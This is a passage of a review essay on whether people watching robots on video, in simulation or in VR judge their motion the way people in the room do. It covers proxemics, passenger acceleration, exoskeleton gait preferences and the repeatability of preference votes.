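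People's ratings of how efficiently the robot did its task also differed between live and video. In the live trials, people sitting at the table did not rate any direction of approach as significantly more efficient (p = 0.52). On video, the same people rated approaches from the front as more efficient than those from behind (p = 0.003). Direction may have mattered more on video because the video showed the robot's entire route, whereas someone sitting at a table can't see a robot coming from behind without turning around.

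These encounters were also gentle. In the pilot, the robot drove at 0.4 m/s, slowed to 0.25 m/s within a metre of the person, and stopped about half a metre away. An operator sat in the room throughout both experiments, and in the larger one people started each approach by speaking to the robot. Participants had little reason to be startled or afraid, so the good agreement may not extend to a robot that approaches quickly or without warning.

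### Opening a door for a robot

In *Vid2Real HRI*, Hauser, Chan and colleagues (2024) made videos to stand in for one encounter, in which a four-legged robot walks up to a closed door and needs a passer-by to press the button that opens it. They filmed from the passer-by's point of view, at the door where they would later run the real test, and asked viewers to imagine being the passer-by.

Online, 385 people each watched four versions and rated the robot's social intelligence from 1 to 5. The average was 3.15 when the robot waited silently, 3.60 when it turned its head towards the person and then the door, 3.61 when it asked for help aloud, and 3.83 when it did both. The researchers then tested two of the versions at the real door, with 13 people each. The silent robot averaged 3.43, and the one that turned its head and spoke averaged 3.95.

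The two versions ranked in the same order live and on video, and both scored somewhat higher live. The gap between them was 0.52 live and 0.68 on video, which suggests that live and video viewers were similarly sensitive to the difference. But few people rated the robot live, and the 95% confidence interval for the live gap runs from about zero to 1.05, so the true live gap could be much smaller or larger than the gap on video.

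The ranking was also easy to reproduce, because Hauser and colleagues chose two versions that differed enough on video for a small live study to detect the difference. They calculated that they would have needed 6,902 people to distinguish the head turn from the spoken request. Nobody therefore knows whether video ratings rank similar behaviours correctly. The experiment is also weak evidence of how the robot's walking affected people, since the clearest difference between the two versions was speech.

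People at the door also behaved differently from how viewers said they themselves would. Eleven of the 13 people opened it for the robot that turned its head and asked, but only one of 13 did for the silent robot. To measure viewers' willingness to help, the researchers had asked them whether the person in the video responded as they themselves would have. The average answer for the silent robot was 3.37 out of 5, slightly on the side of agreement. Viewers may have overestimated how readily they would help, or the video may have made it obvious to them what the silent robot needed.

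Some people at the door missed the head movement and only heard the request. Viewers are less likely to miss a movement in a recording made to show it, so a video can make a subtle movement seem more effective than it would be to someone passing by.

### Does video raise or lower the scores?

*Influence of Simulation and Interactivity on Human Perceptions of a Robot* (Tsoi, Sterneck and colleagues, 2024) compared people who interacted with a robot with people who watched recordings of those interactions. Forty people followed a wheeled robot around a laboratory, then worked with it to investigate an imaginary art theft. The robot led them to a picture, asked them to count objects in it, moved away while they counted, and started back towards them when they had finished. Each person wore a chest camera, and another 40 people each watched the recording of one session. Two more groups of 40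 took part in a simulation of the laboratory. One group steered avatars through the same tasks, and each person in the other group watched a recording of one of those sessions.

Everyone was asked to pay attention to how the robot moved and rated it on the RoSAS questionnaire, this time on a scale from 1 to 7. The average competence ratings for the real robot were:

| | Following the robot | Investigating the art |
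|---|---|---|
| Took part | 4.65 | 5.59 |
| Watched a recording | 5.05 | about 5.29 |

The last figure is calculated from the published averages. In the following task, viewers of the real robot rated it as more competent than participants did (p = 0.05). In the art task, participants gave the higher ratings, with an average of 5.56 compared with the viewers' 5.20 when the real and simulated versions are combined (p = 0.022). Because the difference changed direction between tasks, researchers can't correct for video by adding or subtracting a fixed amount. Tsoi and colleagues describe the differences as small or very small, at about 0.2 standard deviations. Their own test statistics correspond to about 0.4, which is still fairly small.

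The table also suggests that viewers were less sensitive than participants to the difference between tasks. Both groups rated the robot higher in the art task, but the increase was 0.94 points for participants and about 0.24 for viewers. Perhaps participants were impressed that the robot waited for them and came back at the right time, while viewers just saw it drive away and return. The researchers did not test whether the increases differed by more than chance, and the tasks always came in the same order. Because the comparison is between two tasks, it also doesn't show that viewers would be less sensitive to a change in the robot's speed or path.

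Discomfort ratings did not differ significantly between participants and viewers, or between the real and simulated robot. But for the real robot in the art task, participants averaged 2.06 and viewers 1.71 (p = 0.06). The 90% confidence interval for this difference runs from about 0.05 to 0.65 points, so the difference could be larger than half a point. If the difference is real, viewers underestimated how uncomfortable the robot made people.

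Watching on a screen may not explain all of these differences. The researchers used flyers and word of mouth to recruit participants for the real encounter, and an online service to recruit everyone else. The recordings were also silent, and Joosse and colleagues found that a robot's sound can change how fast it seems to approach. Viewers reported more effort than in-person participants did (3.05 against 1.98 out of 7), although only the in-person participants had to walk.

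Each viewer watched one participant's session, so the experiment could also have tested a stricter kind of agreement, whether each viewer's ratings matched those of the participant they watched. If a robot blocked one participant's way and gave another plenty of room, and the second participant rated it higher, people watching good recordings of the two sessions should do the same. The published analysis compares averages and doesn't report how closely the paired ratings matched.

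### Is a simulation better than a video?

Unlike a video, a simulation lets people act, so it might be a better substitute for meeting the robot. Tsoi and colleagues conclude that simulation is preferable to video, partly because ratings of competence and discomfort did not differ significantly between people who steered an avatar and people who met the real robot. This is weak support because each group had only 40 people and the researchers did not test for equivalence.

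Other ratings differed. In the following task, people thought the simulated robot was better than the real one at reading others' behaviour and feelings (2.60 against 2.11 out of 5). Tsoi and colleagues suggest that the robot seemed to understand the avatars well because they behaved so simply. Steering an avatar also took more effort than walking (3.53 against 1.98 out of 7), and the simulation was more frustrating overall. People busy with a keyboard may pay less attention to how the robot moves.

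In *Comparing the Consistency of User Studies Conducted in Simulations and Laboratory Settings*, people assembled blocks with a robot arm, either by hand or with a mouse. Moving blocks with a mouse was faster, so the researchers added a traffic light that showed people when they could pick up the next part. Both groups used the same assembly strategies. For example, most people built three towers layer by layer instead of finishing one at a time.

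This suggests that a simulation can show the order in which people would do a task, but is less informative about how they would feel near the arm. The questionnaire item that came closest to a significant difference was "The way the robot moved made me uncomfortable" (p = 0.07). The researchers had expected people to worry less about a collision in the simulation. They suggest the difference was small because people in the laboratory had been allowed to touch and move the arm beforehand, and 40% of them had already worked with robots. The arm behaved the same way in both versions of the task, so the experiment can't show whether people using a simulation would rank different motions as people in the room would, or be equally sensitive to them.

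### Watching from inside the room

When people only watch a robot, being in the same room seems to change some of their impressions but not others. In *User Responses to a Humanoid Robot Observed in Real Life, Virtual Reality*, Mara, Stein and colleagues (2021) assigned 120 people to watch a conversation between an actor and Roboy, a child-sized humanoid, either live, through a virtual-reality headset, on a 3D screen or on an ordinary screen. The actor and the robot's hidden operator had rehearsed the scene until they could repeat it almost exactly, and the cameras stood where the live audience would sit.

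People felt closest to the scene when they watched it live. Their average on a scale of immediacy, with items such as "Roboy was within my grasp", was 4.88 out of 7 live, 4.48 with the headset, 3.86 in 3D and 3.43 on the ordinary screen. But the four groups did not differ significantly in how eerie or likeable they found the robot, or in whether they would buy one.

So a recording can feel less immediate without clearly changing what people think of the robot. But the experiment was likely to detect only medium or larger effects, so it gives limited support for the idea that average ratings are the same on video and in person. Because everyone saw the same scene, it gives no evidence about whether people watching a video would rank different scenes in the same order as people in the room, or be as sensitive to differences between them. Roboy also sat on a stool and talked, so viewers did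 not have to imagine it coming towards them.

A robot's signals may be much harder to understand in the room than on video. *Legible and Intuitive Multi-modal Robot State and Intent Communication* (Schreiter, Rüppel and colleagues, 2026) tested two ways for a wheeled robot to communicate. One used only a strip of coloured lights. In the other, a small humanoid mounted on the robot gestured, turned its head and usually spoke. The robot announced a turn, asked for attention, reported an error or a blocked path, or showed that it was idle. Ninety-seven people watched short videos online, and 139 visitors to a science museum watched the real robot in groups of 5 to 30.

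On average, people interpreted 65% of the signals correctly online but only 35% in the museum. Nobody in the museum had to get out of the robot's way, so taking part in the interaction can't explain the drop. Online viewers saw the robot from a good angle and could replay the clips, while museum visitors saw each signal once and had to look past other people. Schreiter and colleagues also mention noise and distraction. The two groups were recruited differently, which may explain some of the gap.

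The ranking was more consistent between the online test and the museum. People understood the humanoid's signals better overall (55% correct against 42% for the lights), and the researchers report that understanding of the lights fell more in the museum. The online test therefore identified the better method but overestimated the lights' usefulness and underestimated the humanoid's advantage. These results concern lights, gestures and speech, so they may not apply to the path a robot takes. The video tests of legibility by Dragan and colleagues had no comparable live version.

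People's impressions of how well they understood the robot changed much less than their accuracy did. Ratings of how easy the signals were to interpret fell from 3.33 online to 2.95 in the museum, a drop of about 0.4 standard deviations, compared with about 1.5 for the share of correct answers. Schreiter and colleagues would have missed most of the difference between the two settings if they had relied on ratings alone.

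### Do viewers notice less of the motion?

*Unconscious and Intentional Human Motion Cues for Expressive Robot-Arm Motion Design* (Tashiro, Yonezawa and Yamazoe, 2025) reports the only one of these experiments that varied a robot's timing both live and on video. A small robot arm moved a piece one square forward in Geister, a board game in which players hide which of their pieces they want the opponent to capture. The researchers made six variations on a slow basic version of the movement, each following the same path but with either one phase sped up or one pause shortened from 2 seconds to 0.2.

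Ten people compared each variation with the basic version, first beside the real arm and then, apparently, on video. They used three of the Godspeed scales to rate how humanlike, lifelike and intelligent the arm seemed. They also answered four questions about the task, such as whether the arm seemed rushed or seemed to want the piece to be captured.

To people in the room, the arm seemed more lifelike when it withdrew quickly after placing the piece, and more intelligent when it paused longer before lifting it. On video, none of the differences on the Godspeed scales were significant, but some task-specific effects remained. For example, people more often thought the arm wanted the piece to be captured when it withdrew quickly. Tashiro and colleagues conclude that people interpret motion more strongly and consistently when the robot is physically present.

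The results are too weak to support this. The live and video versions each involved 42 tests, comparing six variations on seven ratings. The researchers reported effects with p-values below 0.1, which about four of 42 tests would produce by chance. They found five live and three on video. At the usual threshold of 0.05, they found two live and one on video, when about two would be expected by chance in each version. The only effect that appeared in both versions was that placing the piece quickly looked rushed, and its p-value was not below 0.05 in either.

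The order could also have weakened the effects on video. If everyone watched the real arm first, they had already made 12 comparisons of very similar movements before they saw the recordings, and may have been bored. The researchers also did not test directly whether the effects were larger live than on video, and an effect can be significant in one version but not the other even if its size barely changes.

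If viewers really are less sensitive, this experiment suggests that video may affect answers about a specific task less than it affects general impressions. A viewer can see that an arm moved hastily, but may not get the same sense that it is alive. With ten people and so many tests, this is only a hypothesis. The other experiments had mixed results. On video, people were more sensitive to the direction the snack came from when they rated efficiency, but less sensitive to the difference between lights and gestures.

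### What happens when researchers pool the results

*Virtually the Same or Realistically Different?* (Esterwood, Guan and colleagues, 2025) combined the results of 34 studies that compared a robot in the room with the same robot on a screen or in virtual reality. It found no significant difference in how humanlike the robot seemed, how strongly people felt that it was a social being (social presence), or how engaged they were with it. The researchers suggest that robots on screens are a viable alternative to physical ones.

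They express each difference as a correlation, where 0 means that physical presence made no difference. Only 9 to 11 studies went into each main result:

| Outcome | Average correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| How humanlike the robot seemed | −0.01 | −0.18 to 0.15 |
| Social presence | −0.12 | −0.41 to 0.16 |
| Engagement | −0.19 | −0.41 to 0.04 |

The result for how humanlike a robot seems is fairly reassuring. The other two intervals are too wide to show that video and in-person ratings are equivalent, since a correlation of −0.41 corresponds to a difference of about 0.9 standard deviations between two groups of equal size.

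Chance also does not explain an estimated 64% to 79% of the variation between the studies' results. An average near zero can therefore hide real effects in opposite directions, as in the two tasks used by Tsoi and colleagues. Esterwood and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend studying when physical presence matters instead of whether it does. They found that the difference between screens and virtual reality did not explain the disagreement.

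Earlier summaries of the literature favoured physical robots. *Detecting the corruption of online questionnaires by artificial intelligence* describes a review of 12 studies in which 79% of the 39 reported effects favoured a robot in the room over one on a screen. Counting effects ignores their size, and researchers may be more likely to report an effect when they find a difference. Esterwood and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis by Roesler and colleagues in which physical robots did better on objective measures, such as people's behaviour, but not on people's own ratings.

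That pattern would matter for studies of how much distance people keep from a robot. Tsoi and colleagues mention an experiment by Bainbridge and colleagues in which people gave a robot more personal space when it was in the room than when they saw it on live video. Someone who rates a robot the same way in both settings may still keep further away from it in person.

The meta-analysis by Esterwood and colleagues did not examine comfort or perceived safety, or compare different ways of moving. None of the direct comparisons above varied a robot's speed, passing distance or braking and measured comfort both live and on video. Some indirect evidence suggests that people rank speeds the same way in both settings. The people in Jafari and colleagues' hallway and those who watched Song and colleagues' recordings of delivery robots were all less comfortable, on average, with the faster robot. But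 the two experiments used different robots and people, so we can't tell from them whether viewers and pedestrians would give the same robot the same score, or whether an extra metre per second would bother them equally.

Researchers could test this by having a robot pass one group of people at several speeds and distances while a second group watches from the side of the room, then showing recordings of the same passes to a third group. Comparing the second and third groups would show how watching on a screen affects ratings, and comparing the first and second would show how taking part affects them. The recordings would need sound and a view from the pedestrian's position, and each group would need enough people for an equivalence test.

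## What can be judged only by someone the robot approaches, touches or carries?

A recording shows where a robot went and when, but it leaves out much of what the person beside the robot could see, hear and feel. The main losses are:

| What a recording removes | What it helps people judge | Evidence that it matters |
|---|---|---|
| True scale and depth | How big the robot is and how close it comes | People misjudge the distance to a virtual robot more than the distance to a real one |
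| Free choice of viewpoint | Where the robot is going | Viewing angle changes how well people guess a robot arm's goal |
| Sound | How fast the robot is and what it will do next | Mismatched engine noise made a real robot seem to approach too fast |
| Threat to one's own body | Whether a distance or speed feels safe | Mostly reasoning |
| The chance to react and see the robot respond | Whether the robot is considerate and under control | People felt less safe when a robot took away their sense of control, but the experiment had no viewers |
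| Contact force | Whether a touch, a push or a worn device is comfortable | Feeling a virtual robot made people like it more, but the experiment had no viewers |
| Acceleration felt through the body | How strong or comfortable a ride is | People can compare movements with their eyes closed, but the experiments had no viewers |

### Being at risk and being able to react

The robot with the glass of water could hit the woman's shins, but not those of the man watching the recording. This seems to make her the better judge of how safe the approach felt, but the comparisons of live and recorded robots changed several things at once, so we can't tell from them how much the threat itself contributes. Viewers can try to imagine being in her place, but many have little experience with robots. Mara and colleagues cite a survey in which 85% of EU citizens had never used one.

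Someone the robot approaches can hold up a hand and see whether it stops, while a viewer sees only how it responded to someone else. This difference affects even simple measurements, such as the stopping distances that Gao and colleagues collected with a mouse button. Everyone had a practice trial, and the researchers measured the distance after the robot had come to a complete stop. Someone who pauses a video doesn't find out how much further the robot would have walked.

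People in a simulation may not have the same reasons to act as people in a real encounter, so they can behave differently even when both groups score similarly. In *Examining the Difference in Human Behavior Between Virtual and Real-World Human-Robot Teaming* (Dallas, Getachew and colleagues, 2026), 28 people guarded computer servers in two university buildings with the help of patrolling robots. Half of them walked around the real buildings, and half steered an avatar through a copy of the buildings on a screen. The groups did not differ significantly in performance or in trust in the robots. But most people in the real buildings stayed in the monitoring room and watched the camera feeds, while those in the simulation patrolled more often. Patrolling the real buildings involved tiring walks, which the simulation did not require.

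### Keeping a distance from real and virtual robots

A virtual-reality headset shows a robot at full size and lets people look at it from any angle. People often keep a virtual robot farther away than a real one, even though it can't hurt them, which suggests that physical danger isn't the only reason they keep their distance.

Li, van Almkerk and colleagues (2019) found in *Comparing Human-Robot Proxemics between Virtual Reality and the Real World* that people preferred to be closer to a real robot than to a virtual one. The robots were a physical Pepper and its virtual copy, according to Li's 2018 thesis of the same name. People also found the virtual robot more discomforting, which could explain why they kept further away.

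Another explanation is that they misjudged the distance. In a headset, the screens stay at a fixed distance from the eyes, so the eyes don't have to refocus when they look from a near object to a far one. *Eye Tracking in Virtual Reality* explains that this gives people less information about depth, and that the lack of natural blur changes how large objects seem.

An experiment with augmented reality, which adds virtual objects to a person's view of the real room, fits this explanation better. In *Assessing Perceived Discomfort and Proxemic Behavior towards Robots* (Herzog, Nertinger and colleagues, 2023), a humanoid robot approached 32 people, once in reality and three times in augmented reality. People kept the virtual robot further away and made larger errors in estimating its distance, but their discomfort ratings did not differ.

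Distances measured in virtual or augmented reality can all be too large and still rank conditions in the right order. People stand further apart in small rooms than in large ones, both in reality and in virtual reality, according to *The Impact of Navigation on Proxemics in an Immersive Virtual Environment* (2025). Herzog and colleagues also conclude that augmented reality is suitable for comparing robots, because people kept the largest virtual robot further away than the smaller ones. But the experiment used only one size of real robot, so it doesn't show that people would also keep larger real robots further away.

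The gap between real and virtual distances also varies from person to person. In *An Interactive Augmented Reality Interface for Personalized Proxemics Modeling*, Nigro, O'Connell and colleagues (2024) had university students stop a small robot, and a virtual copy of it shown in a tablet's camera image, at the distance they found most comfortable. For some students the average distance was the same in both cases, and for others it differed by almost a metre, so a fixed correction would not work here either.

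The researchers instead fitted a statistical model that predicts real stopping distances from virtual ones. It reduced the error by 58% to 88% for the students they tested it on, but these students had some of the largest gaps between real and virtual distances, so there was a lot of error to reduce. Fitting such a model also requires real encounters.

#### Do the differences disappear with practice?

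Plomin, Schweidler and Oehme (2023), in *Virtual reality check*, report that they do. Thirty people followed a wheeled robot around an art gallery with five paintings. Ten did this in a real room, ten in virtual reality and ten on an ordinary screen with a gamepad. On the way to the first painting, they stayed 0.74 m, 0.98 m and 1.98 m from the robot on average. The table shows how much further away people stayed than those in the real room did, in centimetres:

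| | On the way | Painting 1 | Painting 2 | Painting 3 | Painting 4 | Painting 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual reality | 24 | 11 | −8 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Screen | 124 | 87 | 50 | 30 | 28 | 12 |

The gap clearly shrank for people using the screen, but perhaps not because they became more comfortable with the robot. Six of the ten had never used a gamepad. Two people said they had stayed back to fit both the painting and the robot on the screen. After a few paintings, people also knew that the robot would always stop on their right, so they no longer needed to keep it in view.

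The evidence for virtual reality is weaker. The 24 cm gap was measured while people walked behind the robot, and the other figures while they stood at a painting, so part of the drop may be due to the change in activity. At the last painting, the 95% confidence interval runs from 24 cm further away to 22 cm closer, which is still wide compared with the extra distance people kept when the robot tested by Gao and colleagues held its arms out.

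Plomin and colleagues suggest that practice could explain why earlier experiments disagreed. Kamide and colleagues found no significant difference between the distances people kept from virtual and real robots, whereas Li and colleagues did. But people in the gallery chose where to stand beside a robot that was showing them around, and getting used to that may not change how close they would let a robot come if it drove straight at them.

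Li and colleagues also tested sound that seemed to come from the robot's position, but its effects were mixed, so sound doesn't clearly solve the problem either. None of these experiments tested whether adding a robot's motor noise to a recording makes viewers' ratings more like those of people in the room.

### Riding in a vehicle

Someone in a robotic wheelchair or a driverless car can feel its acceleration through the inner ear and through pressure from the seat. The otolith organs in the inner ear contain tiny crystals that rest on sensory hair cells. When the head speeds up or slows down, the crystals lag behind and bend the hairs, which changes how fast the nerves fire. At a constant speed the hairs are no longer bent, so passengers with their eyes closed can't feel how fast they are going. People who are only watching see speed much better than changes in speed.

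de Winkel, Soyka and Bülthoff (2020), in *The role of acceleration and jerk in perception of above-threshold surge motion*, tested whether the felt strength of a movement depends on its acceleration or its jerk. Seven people sat on a moving platform with their eyes closed, while earplugs and white noise masked the sound of the motors. The platform moved them forward for one second at a time. There were 25 movements, which combined five levels of peak acceleration (0.5 to 2.5 m/s²) with five levels of peak jerk (20 to 60 m/s³).

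Each person compared all 300 possible pairs of movements and said which movement in each pair was more intense. They then rated each movement against a reference movement with a value of 100, so one that felt twice as intense would get 200.

Acceleration alone best explained their answers overall. When the researchers added jerk and a term for its interaction with acceleration, acceleration got 88% of the total weight. One person's answers fitted better if jerk slightly weakened the movement, and another person seemed to use different strategies in the two tasks.

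The participants could apparently feel jerk even though they didn't base their answers on it. Some described an "initial kick" followed by a "push", and said they had judged the push. This may be because the researchers asked about intensity. If participants had been asked which movement was smoother, they might have judged the kick.

An earlier experiment by Grant and Haycock had found that both acceleration and jerk made movements feel stronger. Its movements lasted about three seconds instead of one, and a standard model of the otolith organs explains why this matters. The model converts acceleration into a nerve signal using the formula

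$$H(s) = K\,\frac{1+\tau_N s}{(1+\tau_1 s)(1+\tau_2 s)}$$

Here *s* means taking the rate of change, *K* sets the overall size of the signal, and the τ's are time constants. The top of the fraction adds jerk, the rate of change of acceleration, and the bottom smooths out rapid changes. In slow movements, both acceleration and jerk therefore affect the signal. Above about one cycle per second, the smoothing largely cancels the effect of jerk, and the signal follows acceleration. When de Winkel and colleagues put Grant and Haycock's movements into the model, the weights were 86% for acceleration and 14% for jerk, close to the published values of 89% and 11%.

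This could affect how a wheelchair should brake. Suppose it has to stop from 1 m/s within one second. If it brakes evenly, its deceleration is 1 m/s² throughout, with high jerk at the start and end. If its deceleration rises steadily for half a second and then falls steadily to zero over the next half second, the jerk is only 4 m/s³, but the deceleration peaks at 2 m/s². If peak acceleration determines how strong a stop feels, the smoother stop will feel stronger. Spreading the smoother stop over two seconds would lower the peak to 1 m/s² but double the stopping distance.

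#### Strength and discomfort

In *Standards for passenger comfort in automated vehicles*, de Winkel, Irmak and colleagues (2023) asked 23 people, again with their eyes closed, to rate the discomfort of 136 short movements in a driving simulator. Discomfort rose with acceleration, as the researchers had expected. People found movements with higher jerk more comfortable, although the researchers had expected the opposite.

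At a given peak acceleration, a movement with higher jerk is also shorter, so people may have preferred it because it ended sooner. The paper also reports that discomfort fell as movements became longer, which seems to contradict this explanation. This may be because the simulator had too little room for movements that were both long and strong, so the longest ones were also gentle. The effect of jerk is therefore much less certain than that of acceleration.

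In vehicles, acceleration and jerk may also rise together. *Research on the Comfort of Vehicle Passengers Considering the Vehicle Motion State* found that both were related to passengers' comfort while the vehicle was speeding up, so part of jerk's apparent effect may have been due to the strong acceleration that accompanied it.

Jerk may matter more to people who have to keep their balance. De Winkel and colleagues cite a study of Swedish trains in which walking passengers tolerated the least acceleration and jerk, standing passengers tolerated more, and seated passengers tolerated the most. In the 2020 experiment, by contrast, a five-point harness held people in their seats.

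A passenger's sensitivity to acceleration also depends on its direction. *Human sensitivity to vertical self-motion* (Nesti, Barnett-Cowan and colleagues, 2013) reports that ten people tested in darkness were worse at telling vertical accelerations apart than participants in earlier experiments were with horizontal ones. Someone in a robotic lift chair may therefore miss differences in acceleration that they would notice in a wheelchair.

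None of these experiments showed recordings of the rides to people who hadn't taken them. Viewers might be able to pick out a very rough ride, because they can see a passenger's head jolt. There is good reason to think they can't judge finer differences, since they don't feel the acceleration, but these experiments didn't test that.

### Wearing a robot

An exoskeleton is a powered frame that moves or supports the wearer's body. Engineers don't know which way of walking will feel comfortable to a particular person, so some let the wearer choose.

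In *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization*, Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues (2019) asked people to compare gaits while wearing Atalante, an exoskeleton with 12 powered joints that can walk without crutches. The researchers first calculated a library of stable gaits that differed in features such as step length. The wearer walked with one gait, then another, and said which was better or that they had no preference. They could also suggest an improvement, such as a longer step. A program then updated its estimate of how much the wearer liked each gait and picked the next one to try, favouring gaits that seemed promising.

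The program allows for inconsistent answers. If *f*(*A*) and *f*(*B*) are how much the wearer really likes two gaits, the probability of choosing *A* is

$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\left(\frac{f(A)-f(B)}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ is the amount of noise in each impression. If *A* is better by exactly σ, the wearer will choose it about 76% of the time. The method also assumes that people remember how the previous gait felt.

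In an experiment on step length, the program settled on similar but distinct gaits for three wearers. After 20 trials, each of them ranked three gaits without knowing which was which. The six people in a later experiment, *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits* (2020), disagreed more fundamentally. Some consistently preferred gaits that were more statically stable, meaning the wearer could pause mid-step without falling. Others preferred gaits that relied more on momentum, so averaging the group's preferences could produce a gait that nobody likes.

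#### Choosing between forces

The clearest case for asking the wearer comes from a device that helps people walk without replacing their own movement. In *Rapid Online Learning of Hip Exoskeleton Assistance Preferences* (Ramella, Ijspeert and Bouri, 2025), eight healthy people walked on a treadmill in a 5 kg hip exoskeleton whose motors helped swing each leg forwards and backwards. The researchers varied how strongly the motors pushed, when the push peaked and how quickly it built up.

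Each person made 12 comparisons. For each one, they walked for 20 seconds with one pattern of assistance, 5 seconds with none and 20 seconds with another pattern, and then said which pattern they preferred. The researchers kept the trials short so that people wouldn't forget the first pattern. A program used the answers to estimate a reward weight for each of six features of the push.

The eight people ended up with different patterns, but they generally preferred pushes timed to their own movements. When a push comes at the wrong moment, the motor works against the leg. The researchers also tested each person's favourite against an altered version, and people's choices remained consistent. But the alterations were large, changing the peak torque by 2 newton-metres when the original patterns covered a range of only 3. So this test doesn't show that people can detect fine differences.

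The different patterns did not disrupt the normal coordination of people's hips and knees. A viewer would probably have seen much the same walking each time, while the wearer felt different forces. But Ramella and colleagues didn't ask any viewers to choose, so this is an inference from the measurements.

Researchers have also used viewers' preferences to improve walking. *POLAR* (2022) describes similar methods used with exoskeleton wearers, who chose gaits for comfort, and with people who watched a two-legged robot walk and said which gait looked better. Viewers may judge well whether a robot's gait looks stable or natural. A useful experiment would record exoskeleton wearers as they compare gaits and ask viewers to predict the wearers' choices.

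For now, exoskeleton research depends on wearers' judgments, and every comparison takes physical effort. *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization* (2026) notes that collecting preferences from many people in advance takes a lot of resources, so its method learns from each wearer during use. *Context-Continuous Preference Learning for Exoskeleton Personalization* (2026) describes a method that aims to share what it learns between walking conditions, but it still needs studies with people to find out whether this reduces the number of gaits they have to try.

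### Touching a robot

Virtual reality can reproduce some of the feeling of touch. In Yu, Hoggenmüller and colleagues' *Feel the Presence* (2026), people walked along a virtual street where a robot needed help, for example because it was stuck. Twelve people wore gloves that pressed on their fingers and palms and resisted when they gripped something. The researchers compared them with 24 people who had used ordinary hand controllers in an earlier experiment.

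People who wore gloves liked the robot more than people who used controllers did (by 0.81 points on a seven-point scale) and reported more emotional trust in it (by 1.01 points). They also felt more strongly that the robot was there with them. They treated it more physically, and some tapped it, used their feet or pulled its flagpole. Six controller users had trouble judging distances, compared with one person who wore gloves.

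But both groups helped the robot in about 96–97% of trials, and their discomfort ratings did not differ significantly. The confidence interval for the difference in discomfort runs from 0.38 points lower with gloves to 0.66 points higher, so the experiment doesn't rule out that gloves increase discomfort by more than half a point.

Touch may not explain all of these results, because the gloves also left people's hands free, while the controllers had to be held. One person said that they couldn't have given the robot a high-five with a controller. Touching the robot through the gloves didn't feel fully real, because the gloves didn't reproduce friction and pushing the robot took too little force for its weight. The equipment included a 9 kg backpack and cables that restricted movement.

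More importantly, people in this experiment touched the robot when they chose to. Someone whom a robot washes, lifts or helps to dress has less control over the timing and force of the contact. There is little research even on the moment before such contact. *Effects of appearance and gender on pre-touch proxemics in virtual reality* notes that few studies have measured how close people let an approaching hand come. A viewer can see where a robot's hand lands and perhaps whether the person flinches, but has to guess how hard the hand presses.

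## Do people agree with one another, and do their judgements last?

Some exoskeleton wearers disagreed about which kind of gait was better. But people can give different answers without disagreeing, because anyone comparing two similar motions may hesitate and choose differently next time.

### Why a vote can split 60 to 40

Suppose 100 people compare two ways for the robot with the glass of water to approach the armchair, and 60 choose A while 40 choose B. Perhaps they all slightly prefer A, but the difference is so small that each has only a 60% chance of choosing it on any one occasion. The split then comes from noise within each person. Or perhaps 60 people would choose A every time and 40 would choose B every time, in which case the split comes entirely from disagreement between people.

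If the split comes from noise in people's judgements, A is slightly better for everyone. In the formula Tucker and colleagues used for exoskeletons, a 60% chance of choosing A means A is better by about a third of the noise in a single impression. If the split comes from disagreement between people, a robot that always uses A will bother 40 people on every delivery.

If 100 people split 60 to 40 between A and B, they may have different, fixed preferences, or each person may have a 60% chance of choosing A. Researchers can find out which by asking the same people the same question again. With fixed preferences, all 100 would repeat their answers. If each person had a 60% chance of choosing A, only about 52 would, because the probability of giving the same answer twice is 0.6² + 0.4², or 0.52. The vote would be about 60 to 40 both times in either case.

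Most real groups probably lie somewhere in between. Let *p* be one person's probability of choosing A, *m* its average across people and *v* its variance. The share of people who should repeat their answer is

$$R = 1 - 2m(1-m) + 2v$$

With an *m* of 0.6, this is 0.52 + 2*v*, so researchers can work out from the repeat rate how much people differ.

Two answers per person don't show how people differ, though. Suppose 20 people always choose A, while the other 80 can't see any difference and guess. The vote again splits 60 to 40, and 60 people repeat their answer. Researchers would get the same numbers if half the people chose A 80% of the time and the other half chose it 40% of the time. More repeats would help distinguish these cases. With ten answers each, about 20 people would choose A every time in the first case and about five in the second.

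When researchers show a pair of clips a second time, they should swap the clips' positions, since someone who always picks the one on the left would otherwise look perfectly consistent. Showing other pairs in between makes it harder for people to repeat their first answer from memory.

People's preferences may also change as they get used to a robot. They would then give the same answers within an hour but not a month later. The overall vote might not show this, since a 60 to 40 split stays the same if ten people switch from A to B and ten others switch from B to A. To detect such changes, a study would need to ask the same people the same questions again, both within a session and weeks later.

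### What 930 people chose

In an online experiment reported in *The Influence Of Demographic Variation On The Perception Of Industrial Robot Movements* (Hostettler, 2024), 930 people watched five videos of an industrial robot arm. About 69% of them were from Europe, and the rest were from Africa or North America. Each video showed two versions of a movement, one after the other, in random order, and people had to say which they preferred.

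The table shows the percentage of each group that chose the version named first. The figures for everyone are calculated from the published results for men and women.

| Pair | Everyone | Men | Women | 30 and under | 31 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approach from the side, not straight ahead | 61 | 59 | 62 | 57 | 65 |
| Large movements, not small | 60 | 60 | 59 | 57 | 63 |
| Conventional rotations, not unconventional | 64 | 65 | 63 | 64 | 64 |
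| Smooth movement, not nervous | 78 | 75 | 80 | 76 | 79 |
| Slow movement, not fast | 50 | 43 | 57 | 46 | 56 |

Hostettler also compared people by location, education, experience with robots and affinity for technology. On every pair except speed, all of these groups had the same majority preference. On speed, most men preferred the fast movement and most women the slow one, and younger people leaned towards fast while older people leaned towards slow. The share of people who chose smooth movement differed by location. It was 81% among Europeans, 79% among North Americans and 64% among Africans. Education and affinity for technology had no significant effect on any pair.

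Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. The analysis included 35 tests, and about two would reach the usual 5% threshold even if demographics made no difference. This casts doubt on whether older people more strongly prefer the side approach (p = 0.036) and whether experienced people more strongly prefer large movements (p = 0.023). The effects of gender and age on speed are less likely to be due to chance.

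Even those effects are little help in predicting an individual's choice. A statistical model given all six characteristics of each person correctly predicted 59.6% of the choices about speed, while always guessing the more popular version would be right about 50% of the time. For the other four pairs, the model did no better than always guessing the more popular version. A robot that picked its speed by the user's gender would choose the wrong speed for about 43% of these people.

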